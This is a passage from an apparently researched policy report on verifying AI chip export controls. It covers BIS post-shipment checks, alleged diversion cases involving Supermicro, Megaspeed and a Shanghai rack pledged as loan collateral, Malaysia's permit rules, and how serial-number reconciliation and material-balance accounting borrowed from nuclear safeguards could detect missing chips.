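The following calculation therefore assumes that data centers outside the United States receive a million controlled chips a year, in 125,000 eight-GPU servers. That figure is meant to be cautious. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a million chips of the usual mix would be about 6% of that. The calculation also assumes that BIS makes 1,786 post-shipment verifications a year, as in fiscal 2025, and that the officer inspects every server in the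 chosen shipment.

| Share of checks that concern AI servers | Servers per shipment | Servers checked | Share of 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 10 | About 1,800 | 1.4% |
| One in ten | 50 | About 8,900 | 7% |
| All | 50 | About 89,000 | 71% |

Reaching the coverage in the last row would require officers to stop checking all other controlled products. Realistic coverage is therefore a few percent, and probably less where officers check only some of the machines.

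Coverage depends as much on the size of each site as on the number of visits. Fifty halls with 2,000 servers each would hold 100,000 of the 125,000 servers, and BIS could visit 50 sites a year with its present staff. Such visits would work against a cloud company that buys in bulk as a front for smuggling, but would do little about shell companies that order ten servers at a time through resellers. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but costly, and would keep them for high-risk exports.

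### Inspection as a condition of approval

An ordinary check begins with a request to a company that may never have expected one. Under the data center version of the validated end-user program, the operator had to agree to inspection before it received any chips. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, an approved operator received a letter listing its conditions, and inspectors could visit to see whether it met them.

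The operator also had to report to BIS twice a year on its current inventory of controlled items, when each arrived and who received it, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were. Companies that reexported chips to the operator had to send their own half-yearly reports, with quantities, values and export classifications. BIS could have compared the operator's figures with the reexporters' before sending anyone, and chosen to inspect the site with the largest discrepancy. The operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, so an inspector who found chips missing would have had few other sites to check.

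According to Export Compliance Daily's description of the terms, reexporters did not have to include serial numbers in their reports, so the comparison would have been between totals. Even if the program did not survive the November rule, BIS could attach similar conditions to ordinary licenses for the five newly restricted countries, and an operator that wants thousands of chips has a strong reason to accept them.

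### Advance notice and host consent

Critics of end-use checks object to advance notice as well as to the small number of checks. The buyer usually knows that the officer is coming, which gives a dishonest buyer time to borrow servers, relabel cases or prepare an explanation. But notice is hard to avoid, because US officials have no right of entry abroad, data centers don't admit strangers to locked halls, and somebody has to be there to find the machines and the papers. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the visit but withhold the list of serial numbers until the officer is on site.

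The host government's consent is harder to work around. The number of verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong fell to 62 in fiscal 2022, then rose to 238 in fiscal 2023. BIS announced its 60-day deadlines just after fiscal 2023 began, and they probably helped, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter.

BIS now has a stronger threat to use in Southeast Asia, because its November rule warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system. Cooperation also depends on what the US gives in return. Singapore's police joined the US check on Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Singaporean government says it got "limited information or assistance" when it asked for American help that September, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its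 transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

BIS also loses track of checks it has approved. Of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, the inspector general found 99 still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth about $1.75 million, and specialists had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year, although BIS guidance gives specialists five to ten days to close a check after they receive the results. The case system could not send reminders, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

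BIS accepted the June audit's recommendations but rejected its finding that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also rejected the May audit's recommendation that it calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS argued that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush. It cited the almost 20% of Russia and Belarus checks that came back unfavorable or unverified as evidence that its specialists can find suspicious buyers. The inspector general answered that limited staff make it more important to decide where checks are needed. BIS already sets yearly targets for the number of checks, so its objection to a risk-based target is weak.

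### The dispute over Commerce's chip cases

An unfavorable check has an effect only if someone acts on it, and former officials allege that the Commerce Department stopped acting on many of its chip cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on December 3, describes investigators who turned to the FBI because of interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said "cases died inside Commerce". CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), published in November, reported similar complaints from former employees.

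Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The Commerce Department had already defended its record on November 16 in the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The two departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and that export penalties had risen 18-fold.

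The penalties provide little evidence about AI chips. Of the roughly $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in 2025, $95 million was against Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design tools to Chinese companies on the Entity List. The prosecutions are better evidence in the department's favor, particularly the Supermicro case, in which BIS helped lead the investigation. They don't refute the allegation, though, because a few large cases could go ahead while dozens of smaller ones stalled, and cases that investigators took to the FBI could still end in charges.

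The audits can't settle the matter either, because they cover checks from fiscal 2020 to 2024, before Lutnick took office. BIS blames the weaknesses on the previous administration, but some of the neglected checks stayed open until the auditors, who worked into early 2026, pointed them out. A count of the AI chip leads that BIS opened in 2025, with the outcome of each, would show much more, but BIS has not published one. Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that Lutnick would face questions from senators, and CBS News gives the date as December 17.

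## What have the diversion cases shown about serial numbers and counts?

Only a few diversion cases are public in enough detail to show which records failed. In the largest, prosecutors allege that a seller's auditors counted 2,107 servers after the real machines had gone to China. In another, a serial number in a Chinese loan filing let a server maker find the original sale within days.

Much of the evidence is still allegation, and no court has yet tried the facts of the Supermicro, Megaspeed or Shanghai cases. An indictment sets out what prosecutors think they can prove, and a guilty plea establishes only the guilt of the person who enters it.

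### Supermicro's count of 2,107 servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert its AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, allegedly helped get them to China. The company, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

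Company-1 looked like an ordinary customer in the records. It sent purchase orders, received deliveries and had end-user documents in its name that prosecutors say were false. The most suspicious thing in Supermicro's own files was how fast the account grew. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) recounts from the indictment that Company-1 was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million of revenue. Sales to Company-1 eventually totaled 25 times that amount.

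In January 2025 the US government announced new AI export restrictions that were due to take effect on May 13. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Honest buyers also rush to beat a deadline, so a jump in orders that spring would not have distinguished Company-1 from other customers.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growth, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to do the first inspection, in late 2024, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

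A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed the auditors nonworking substitutes for servers that were already in China. The compliance employee assigned to check the units was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days. If the allegations are true, the audit was worse than no audit, because it gave Supermicro a reason to keep selling.

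The auditors' count of 2,107 servers also cannot show whether any were missing without the number they expected to find, which the Department of Justice's press release does not give. If the servers at issue held about 80,000 chips, as Epoch AI estimates, and had eight chips each, Company-1 bought about 10,000 servers over the two years, at an average price of $250,000. The auditors would then have seen about a fifth of them, though Company-1 may have bought some of the rest after August.

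Checking the electricity supply would have been a better test. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts and 10,000 would need about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Supermicro could have asked the landlord and the power company to confirm the supply, and neither had an obvious reason to lie for Company-1.

Long storage is also expensive for a genuine cloud company. If a $250,000 server lasts six years, it loses about $3,500 in value each month, so 2,107 idle servers would lose more than $7 million a month. Some honest buyers must store servers until a building gets power, but they can usually show the building.

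### The December 2025 inspection and the plea

The Commerce Department sent its own officer to Company-1 in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same substitute units for the visit and altered the units' identification. Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions while pretending to work for Company-1's law firm.

The officer could not have detected the substitutes by checking their labels against a list of serial numbers if the labels carried numbers from that list. Somebody would have had to switch on a sample of the machines and read the numbers electronically. Remote monitoring, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, would have received no data from boxed units in a warehouse, though the lack of data could have been a warning.

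The public evidence of the substitution comes from surveillance cameras and the defendants' messages. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one recording to December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection. Prosecutors have not said publicly whether they learned of the scheme from the footage or already suspected it when the officer arrived. This matters for judging end-use checks, because if officials were already suspicious, the visit may have been a way to collect evidence, and the substitutes may never have fooled them.

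Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates his written agreement November 12 and reports that he must give prosecutors information and testimony on request. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027.

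The plea makes the account of the inspections much more credible, since Sun is accused of preparing them. It does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the company had itself been deceived, and it has cut ties with all three men. In August it said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro's independent directors have also opened an investigation. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in AlixPartners for forensic accounting, and both firms report directly to two of those directors (Fortune, 2026). That is a better arrangement than the late-2024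 audit, in which an accused manager allegedly chose the auditor.

An older case against Supermicro is closed, and the company pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. BIS charged that servers, motherboards and cases went through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003, and that Supermicro's export declarations wrongly stated that the goods needed no license. The company paid about $455,000 to three agencies and set up an internal export control program. The documents named a buyer in a permitted country, but the goods went on to Iran. Gerut points out that prosecutors allege the same pattern two decades later. Supermicro declined to comment on the Iran violations.

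### Megaspeed: an investigation without a published list

Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed failed to find about 50,000 of its chips, though Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them. The chronology that the Departments of Commerce and Justice published on November 16, 2026, shows how long officials took to reach even this uncertain result.

- In 2024, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
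- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Officials therefore waited at least four months, and possibly more than a year, before requesting the sales records, the obvious starting point for any count. They may have had a good reason, because a request to the seller can alert the customer. The request rightly went beyond Nvidia's direct sales, which would have missed the machines Megaspeed bought from server makers.

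The two departments did not say what the agents found in June. If they visited Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could have examined its contracts and purchase records but not the machines it kept in other countries. When a company has equipment in several countries, inspectors need to visit the sites at nearly the same time, or the company can show them the same machines twice.

Nvidia's ban also did not end the deliveries. Megaspeed reportedly imported Nvidia chips until November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show its Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The suppliers included a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.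 Some of these goods may have been ordered before the ban, and "Nvidia hardware" can include products that need no license. Still, a chip designer's refusal to sell has limited effect if server makers keep filling orders.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026, along with six companies it regards as affiliates. The six are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), so the Indonesian subsidiary does not appear to be among them. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that Commerce had still not explained the delay, even though the Departments of State, Treasury and War had supported the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said publicly that the decision was up to Commerce.

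The listing may make Megaspeed's chips harder to find. Listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates, so Megaspeed has less reason to send failed GPUs back to their maker. Nvidia and the server makers would have learned from those returns some of the serial numbers that Megaspeed still held. BIS could recover part of that information by asking the makers for records of every Megaspeed repair return before the listing.

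Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors have not announced charges against it, and neither Nvidia nor the US government has published a reconciled list of Megaspeed's chips. The shortfall of 50,000 therefore still has several possible explanations and warrants investigation.

### A rack pledged to a bank in Shanghai

The best public example of a serial number proving useful comes from a loan. In November 2026, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Its collateral included a GB300 NVL72 rack, whose serial number appeared in documents filed with Chinese regulators. Bloomberg found the filings, and The Business Times carried its report on November 27 as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and the GB300, cannot legally be sent to China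 without a US license.

On November 30, Gigabyte said it had matched the number to a system it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the machine had reached China. It believed it had later made some smaller shipments to the same buyer. Gigabyte promised to stop deliveries if it found the customer had broken its agreement.

The match took three days once the serial number was public. By then the rack had been out of Gigabyte's hands for about a year, and Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company. Its sales file had been good enough to make the match all along, but Gigabyte had no way of knowing that one of its serial numbers had appeared in a Chinese bank's paperwork.

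The borrower probably put the serial number in writing because the lender needed to know exactly which machine it could seize. CoreWeave's lenders ask for rack serial numbers for the same reason. A company with smuggled hardware can avoid the maker's warranty service, but it may have to identify the hardware to a bank if it wants to borrow against it.

A second loan shows why the serial number mattered. Another firm, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency. Bloomberg reports that the loan documents described a GB200 server at the same data center, but mentions no serial number. A model name alone cannot identify a particular sale because it applies to every buyer of that model.

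I think the loan filing and Gigabyte's match together are strong evidence that the rack reached Shanghai, because the bank and Gigabyte had no apparent reason to coordinate their records. A borrower could still copy a serial number or pledge a machine it does not have, although it would need to know a genuine number that matched a GB300 rack. A rack number also does not prove that all 72 GPUs are still inside.

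The size of the loan suggests there was more equipment. At roughly $34,000 a chip, the average implied by Megaspeed's reported imports, a 72-chip rack would cost about $2.4 million. Even if a GB300 rack costs twice that, the loan was nearly three times the rack's price. Either the bank took other security, or the serial number belongs to one of several racks.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing, according to Chinese central bank records. Much of the equipment was registered at the same site. At $34,000 a chip, the total would be at most about 8,000 chips, and probably fewer, since it may include other hardware. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025. The filings connect the equipment to companies linked to her but don't show that Megaspeed sent it there.

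US officials could search these records themselves. They would find only equipment that somebody has pledged as collateral, and borrowers may leave out serial numbers now that the press has reported the match. But officials could send the serial numbers in existing filings to server makers, and each number would take little effort to check.

### Smaller cases in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States

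EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips had entered China. If each server had eight GPUs, that would be 592 of 1,040 chips.

A partial diversion is harder to catch than a complete one. Suppose the buyer kept the other 56 servers. If the buyer chose five machines to show an inspector, all five would be there. If the inspector chose five at random from the seller's list of 130, the chance of all five being there would be about 1.3%. Both checks take the same amount of work, but the random one requires the seller's serial numbers.

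In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving 917 servers, alleging that the men had deceived the suppliers about who would use them. Singapore's law minister said soon afterward that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that officials did not know for certain whether they had gone any farther. Because the charge rests on what the buyers told the suppliers, prosecutors do not have to find the servers to prove it. A false end-user statement therefore gives prosecutors a crime to charge, even though the statement may do nothing to stop a determined smuggler.

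American cases have exposed weaknesses in other documents. EconoTimes describes shipments from Los Angeles whose papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. The papers appeared valid when the goods left because exports there did not need licenses at the time, but an export filing can't show what happens after the goods arrive. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer of GPUs bound for China was a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a real-estate deal. Even if the invoice had listed every chip correctly, the customer's name could have been a warning sign.

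The date of sale can matter as much as the buyer. Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Local resellers supplied the servers after the United States tightened its controls in November 2023, but Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had bought them before then. Serial numbers would have let the makers look up when they shipped each server. Gigabyte said it followed Taiwanese law and international regulations.

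### When sellers check their own customers

Sellers' checks have worked best before delivery. In one case, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy servers for China in the name of companies in Thailand. In October 2023 they ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained controlled chips. According to the Department of Justice, the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand in early February 2024 but could not, and the purchase was never completed.

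In April 2024 one of the three allegedly tried again, with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers. He signed a certificate naming that company as the end user, but this deal also failed. The Daily Signal reports that the complaint credits Nvidia and Supermicro with alerting federal law enforcement.

Prosecutors say the alleged Supermicro scheme also began around October 2023. If they are right, Supermicro was helping the authorities with one suspicious buyer while its co-founder was supplying another. The controls stopped outsiders with a poor cover story but did much less against a customer whose orders had a board member's support.

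The two cases also differ in what the seller had to find out. Before delivery, it had to determine whether a company in Thailand was a plausible user of 600 advanced servers, and getting no answer was reason enough to refuse the sale. After delivery to Company-1, it had to prove that thousands of machines were missing while people on both sides of the sale allegedly tried to hide this. By then the seller had been paid, and more orders were waiting.

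Gigabyte relies largely on customers' promises. It requires them to pledge in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed organizations. TechSpot points out that a seller cannot learn from a signed pledge where a rack goes after it ships. The pledge does help Gigabyte cut off a customer who breaks it, but only if someone discovers the breach.

Nvidia was in a more awkward position with Megaspeed because it was counting chips at a large customer, and a bad result would have embarrassed Nvidia too. Stanciuc reports that Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. Nothing public shows that the relationship affected the count, but it makes Nvidia's unpublished finding that substantially all the chips were there hard to accept without the list behind it. Nvidia said on November 30 that it would appoint a compliance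 officer who reports to both Jensen Huang and the board.

A seller could fix part of this by hiring an outside auditor who reports to the directors, giving the auditor the serial numbers from its shipping file, and letting the auditor choose which machines to open and switch on. Sales staff would have no part in choosing the auditor or arranging the visit. On a $2.5 billion account, even a large audit would cost a tiny fraction of the revenue. But sellers have little commercial reason to look closely, so BIS would probably have to make such audits a condition of large licenses.

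The four best-documented cases compare as follows. The delays are approximate because officials have not said exactly when they first knew of each diversion.

| Case | Record that failed | Record that worked | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (one guilty plea; two defendants not tried) | End-user papers, leases and the August 2025 count | Messages and camera footage | Up to two years or so from the first sales to the charges |
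| Megaspeed (under investigation; denies wrongdoing) | Sales and import totals without a public list of serial numbers | Comparison of imports with Nvidia's first count, which exposed a gap but did not explain it | About two years or more from the first reported imports to the count |
| Shanghai rack (no charges announced) | The written assurance that Gigabyte requires from buyers | Serial number in a loan filing, matched to Gigabyte's sales file | About a year after the sale |
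| Thai orders (charges, not proven) | End-user names and a signed certificate | The chip maker's attempt to verify the buyer | About four months after the first order, before any delivery |

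## How would a facility's inventory be matched against shipment records?

Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack in three days because the press had published a serial number that Gigabyte could look up in its list. Checking a whole data center requires comparing the sellers' lists with the operator's list and a physical count, then explaining every difference, a process accountants call reconciliation. Companies already keep most of the necessary records, but sellers, operators and customs offices each hold only some of them.

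### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | Does it identify individual chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's sales and warranty files | Nvidia and other chip makers | Generally yes, but the first buyer is often a server maker |
| Server maker's build and sales files | Supermicro, Dell, Gigabyte and others | Racks and servers, yes; GPUs if the factory saved their numbers |
| Resale invoices and packing lists | Distributors and resellers | Sometimes |
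| US export filings | US government | No |
| Customs declarations | Customs offices in each country | No |
| License applications and reports | BIS | Not known for the new reports |
| Malaysian export permits | Malaysia's trade ministry | Probably not |
| Asset database and software readings | Operator | Servers, yes; GPUs if the operator reads them |
| Repair tickets | Operator | Often only the failed chip |
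| Repair return files | Chip maker or server maker | Generally both the failed chip and its replacement |
| Transfer and sale papers | Both parties to the move | Sometimes |
| Disposal certificates | Recycler and operator | Sometimes |

The most useful of these is the server maker's build file, if it shows which GPUs left the factory in which server. With it, an investigator can look up a single rack number and get the numbers of its 72 GPUs.

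Government records are much less useful for matching, but they can reveal buyers whom no seller has mentioned. A customs declaration might show $12 million of computers delivered to a warehouse missing from every server maker's customer file, which would give officials an address to visit. BIS now takes "exclusion notes", which are reports on US-owned buyers under its November rule. These would help with matching if BIS required them to include serial numbers.

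### Malaysia's permits and its missing import list

Countries that chips pass through could supply a record that neither the seller nor the operator controls. Malaysia tried to create such a record in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export powerful American AI chips or ship them through the country (MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025)).

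The ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company to notify the government at least 30 days before it ships an unlisted item if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will use the item for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or dealing with people who do. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no such suspicion need not give notice. The ministry's press statement, however, describes a permit requirement for every shipment, and the law firm was unsure which version officials would enforce.

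A trader who sent 100 servers to an online retailer in China could argue that it did not have to notify Malaysia, so an investigator who found no permit could not assume that the servers were still in Malaysia.

When an exporter does apply, the application must include a reexport license from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification of the product, according to *MITI Directive on Export, Transshipment and Transit of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chips*. BIS could quickly confirm whether it had issued the license, but a license normally covers a quantity and a classification covers a model, so neither would identify particular chips.

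The permit rule also does not cover chips that arrive in Malaysia and stay. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026)). He asked the United States to name the importers and data center operators so that Malaysia could enter them in its own registry and watch for onward shipments. By then the government had told the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host or lease capacity to Megaspeed and its listed affiliates, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

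Malaysian customs must already have import declarations for most of these servers. The problem is probably that the customs codes group AI servers with ordinary ones. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that Malaysia is reviewing, with help from customs, whether companies lawfully reexported the chips they imported or routed through the country. Without a list of imports, the review can examine declared exports but will struggle to find undeclared ones.

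The United States may not be able to provide a complete list of shipments, because its export filings omit servers that were shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The server makers could fill most of the gap from their own sales records.

### Joining the lists

Suppose an independent auditor wants to match the inventory of a data center in Johor with about 20,000 chips. The work has six steps.

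1. Choose a cut-off, such as midnight on September 30, and apply it to every list and every site the operator runs.
2. Collect the sellers' lists and the operator's list separately. An operator that saw the sellers' list first could copy any missing numbers into its own database.
3. Convert racks and servers into chips, using the server makers' build files. Each eight-GPU server becomes eight lines and each NVL72 rack becomes 72.
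4. Clean up the serial numbers. Spreadsheets drop leading zeros, people type the letter O for a zero, and some boards give several GPUs the same number. The auditor should also add the maker and part number to each line, in case two makers have used the same serial number.
5. Apply the known movements. Remove the chips that went out for repair, moved, sold or retired, and add the replacements. The result is the list of chips that should be there.
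6. Compare that list with the chips the operator has, matching servers first and then the GPUs inside them.

The last step takes a computer a few seconds. Steps 3 and 5 take most of the time because the auditor needs documents from other companies. For example, if a server matches but two of its eight GPUs don't, the auditor needs the maker's return file to confirm that the two were replaced in ordinary repairs.

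Every serial number then falls into one of five classes.

| Result | Innocent explanations | Suspicious explanations | Next inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The chip is where it should be | Copied serial number; machine borrowed for the count | Read the number from the running chip |
| Shipped but not held | In transit, in a box, out for repair, or at another site | Never arrived, or sold on after arrival | Delivery receipt, maker's return file, date the chip last reported |
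| Held but never shipped there | Repair replacement, purchase through a reseller, or transfer from another site | Bought from a smuggler, or brought in to replace a diverted chip | Purchase invoice, then the maker's record of the first buyer |
| Duplicated | Entered twice, or a number shared by GPUs on one board | Copied labels, or one machine shown at two sites | Read the UUIDs at both places at the same time |
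| Held elsewhere | Lawful resale or move, or a repaired chip sent to another customer | Diversion | Trace each owner and check that each move had any permission it needed |

Many mismatches will come in pairs. If a clerk mistypes one digit of a serial number in the inventory, the real number will appear as shipped but not held, and the mistyped one as held but never shipped there. Software can pair numbers that differ by one character, and a technician can check each pair by reading the serial number of the chip in the recorded slot.

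An auditor can't tell from one facility's records that a missing chip is "held elsewhere". That takes outside evidence, such as another operator's list, a seized shipment or a document like the Shanghai loan filing. Until such evidence appears, the auditor can only class the chip as "shipped but not held", as they would a chip overlooked in a storeroom.

A match doesn't prove that the facility has a chip legally. Every serial number in a Kuala Lumpur data center could match even if the buyer had a Chinese parent company and lacked the license that BIS requires, so the auditor would have to check the buyer's ownership and the tenants separately. Comparing the inventory with the facility's workload also helps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that inspections should tally with data centers' reports of how much computing they do. An operator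 that claims 20,000 chips in service but has billed for only 12,000 should be able to explain how it uses the other 8,000.

### Working the balance

A balance compares totals, so an operator can calculate one before matching any serial numbers. Here is one for the Johor facility over a year.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 20,000 |
| Received from sellers | + 4,100 |
| Sent for repair | − 900 |
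| Replacements received | + 850 |
| Moved to other sites | − 1,500 |
| Retired | − 300 |
| Expected | 22,250 |
| Counted | 22,090 |
| Missing | 160 |
| Found in a spares store | − 90 |
| Clerical errors | − 40 |
| Unaccounted for | 30 |

Staff had left the spares store out of the count, so adding the 90 chips there raises the count to 22,180. The 40 clerical errors are five eight-GPU servers that staff entered twice on arrival, so correcting them lowers the expected figure to 22,210. The sellers' files would confirm the double entry by showing 4,060 chips shipped instead of 4,100. The remaining difference is 30 chips, or 0.14% of the inventory, worth about $1 million at Megaspeed's average price.

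The serial numbers of the 30 missing GPUs offer clues about where to look for them, while the balance gives only the total. Suppose 24 of them belong to three complete servers and the other six are single GPUs from six different machines. The six were probably sent for repair without a record, and the manufacturer can check whether it received them. Repair errors rarely explain the loss of three whole servers, so the auditor should ask when each last reported over the network, who was on shift, and whether a truck left that day.

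The auditor should check the lines for chips that left as carefully as the 30. The operator subtracted 2,700 chips as sent for repair, moved or retired. If it had smuggled 500 of the 1,500 chips it recorded as moved, the balance would still end at 30. The auditor therefore needs evidence from the other party for each line: the maker's receipts for the 900 sent for repair, the receiving site's records for the 1,500 moved, and proof that the destruction of the 300 retired chips was witnessed or at least scanned. The maker's file should also show why the operator got back 50 fewer chips than it sent. They may still be on the way, or the maker may have given a credit instead.

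The opening figure can also hide a loss. If the operator took the 20,000 from its database and 200 of those chips had already gone, this year's balance would show 230 unaccounted for, and nobody could tell when the 200 had left. An operator could also leave 200 chips out of the opening figure and sell them later without affecting the balance. The first balance therefore needs a physical count, ideally with outsiders present. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose the same order for treaties, locating the chips once through declarations and inspections and then keeping them under watch.

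### When the total is right and the chips are wrong

If an employee took 64 working H100s out of the Johor facility and replaced them with 64 dead ones bought for scrap, every figure in the balance would stay the same. A count of labels or occupied slots would not reveal the swap.

The swap changes the serial numbers but not the shortfall, which always equals the number of expected chips that are absent minus the number of unexpected chips that are present. Before the swap, 30 expected chips were absent and no unexpected chips were present. Afterward, 94 expected chips are absent and 64 unexpected chips are present, so the shortfall is still 30. Because a shortfall of 30 is compatible with any number of swaps, a match should always report both the number of absent chips and the number of unexpected ones.

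Ordinary repairs produce the same pattern, which can hide a theft. If the operator had never recorded the serial numbers of its 850 replacements, the match would show 914 unfamiliar chips, including the 64 scrap ones. Checking these against the maker's return file would account for the 850 replacements and leave the 64 scrap chips unexplained. A match that relies on the operator's own repair tickets would be much weaker, because the employee who swapped the chips could also write 64 false tickets.

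The thief could also move the old labels onto the scrap chips. The printed numbers would then match, and the auditor would have to read the numbers from running chips. The auditor could not read numbers from dead chips, but 64 GPUs that all pass a label check and then fail to start should make the auditor suspicious, since this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The swap would be harder to detect if the substitutes worked and the thief had also altered the software that reports their numbers.

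### How nuclear inspectors balance their books

Inspectors have done this kind of accounting with uranium and plutonium for more than 50 years. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed by treaty not to make them and must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments require the operators of nuclear plants to track and report the material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts on site (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

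The main calculation is the material balance. The operator starts with the last physical inventory, adds everything that has arrived since, subtracts everything that has left, and compares the result with a new physical inventory. The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for". In the Johor case, the equivalent gap is 160 chips before investigation and 30 afterward.

When nuclear material moves between plants, the sender and the receiver each measure it, and the gap between their figures is called the shipper/receiver difference. If a plant ships 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 99.8, the gap may be only measurement error. For chips, the equivalent check would compare the 1,500 that left Johor with the number the other sites received. If the receivers logged 1,492, one eight-GPU server would be missing, and measurement error couldn't explain the gap because chips are counted individually.

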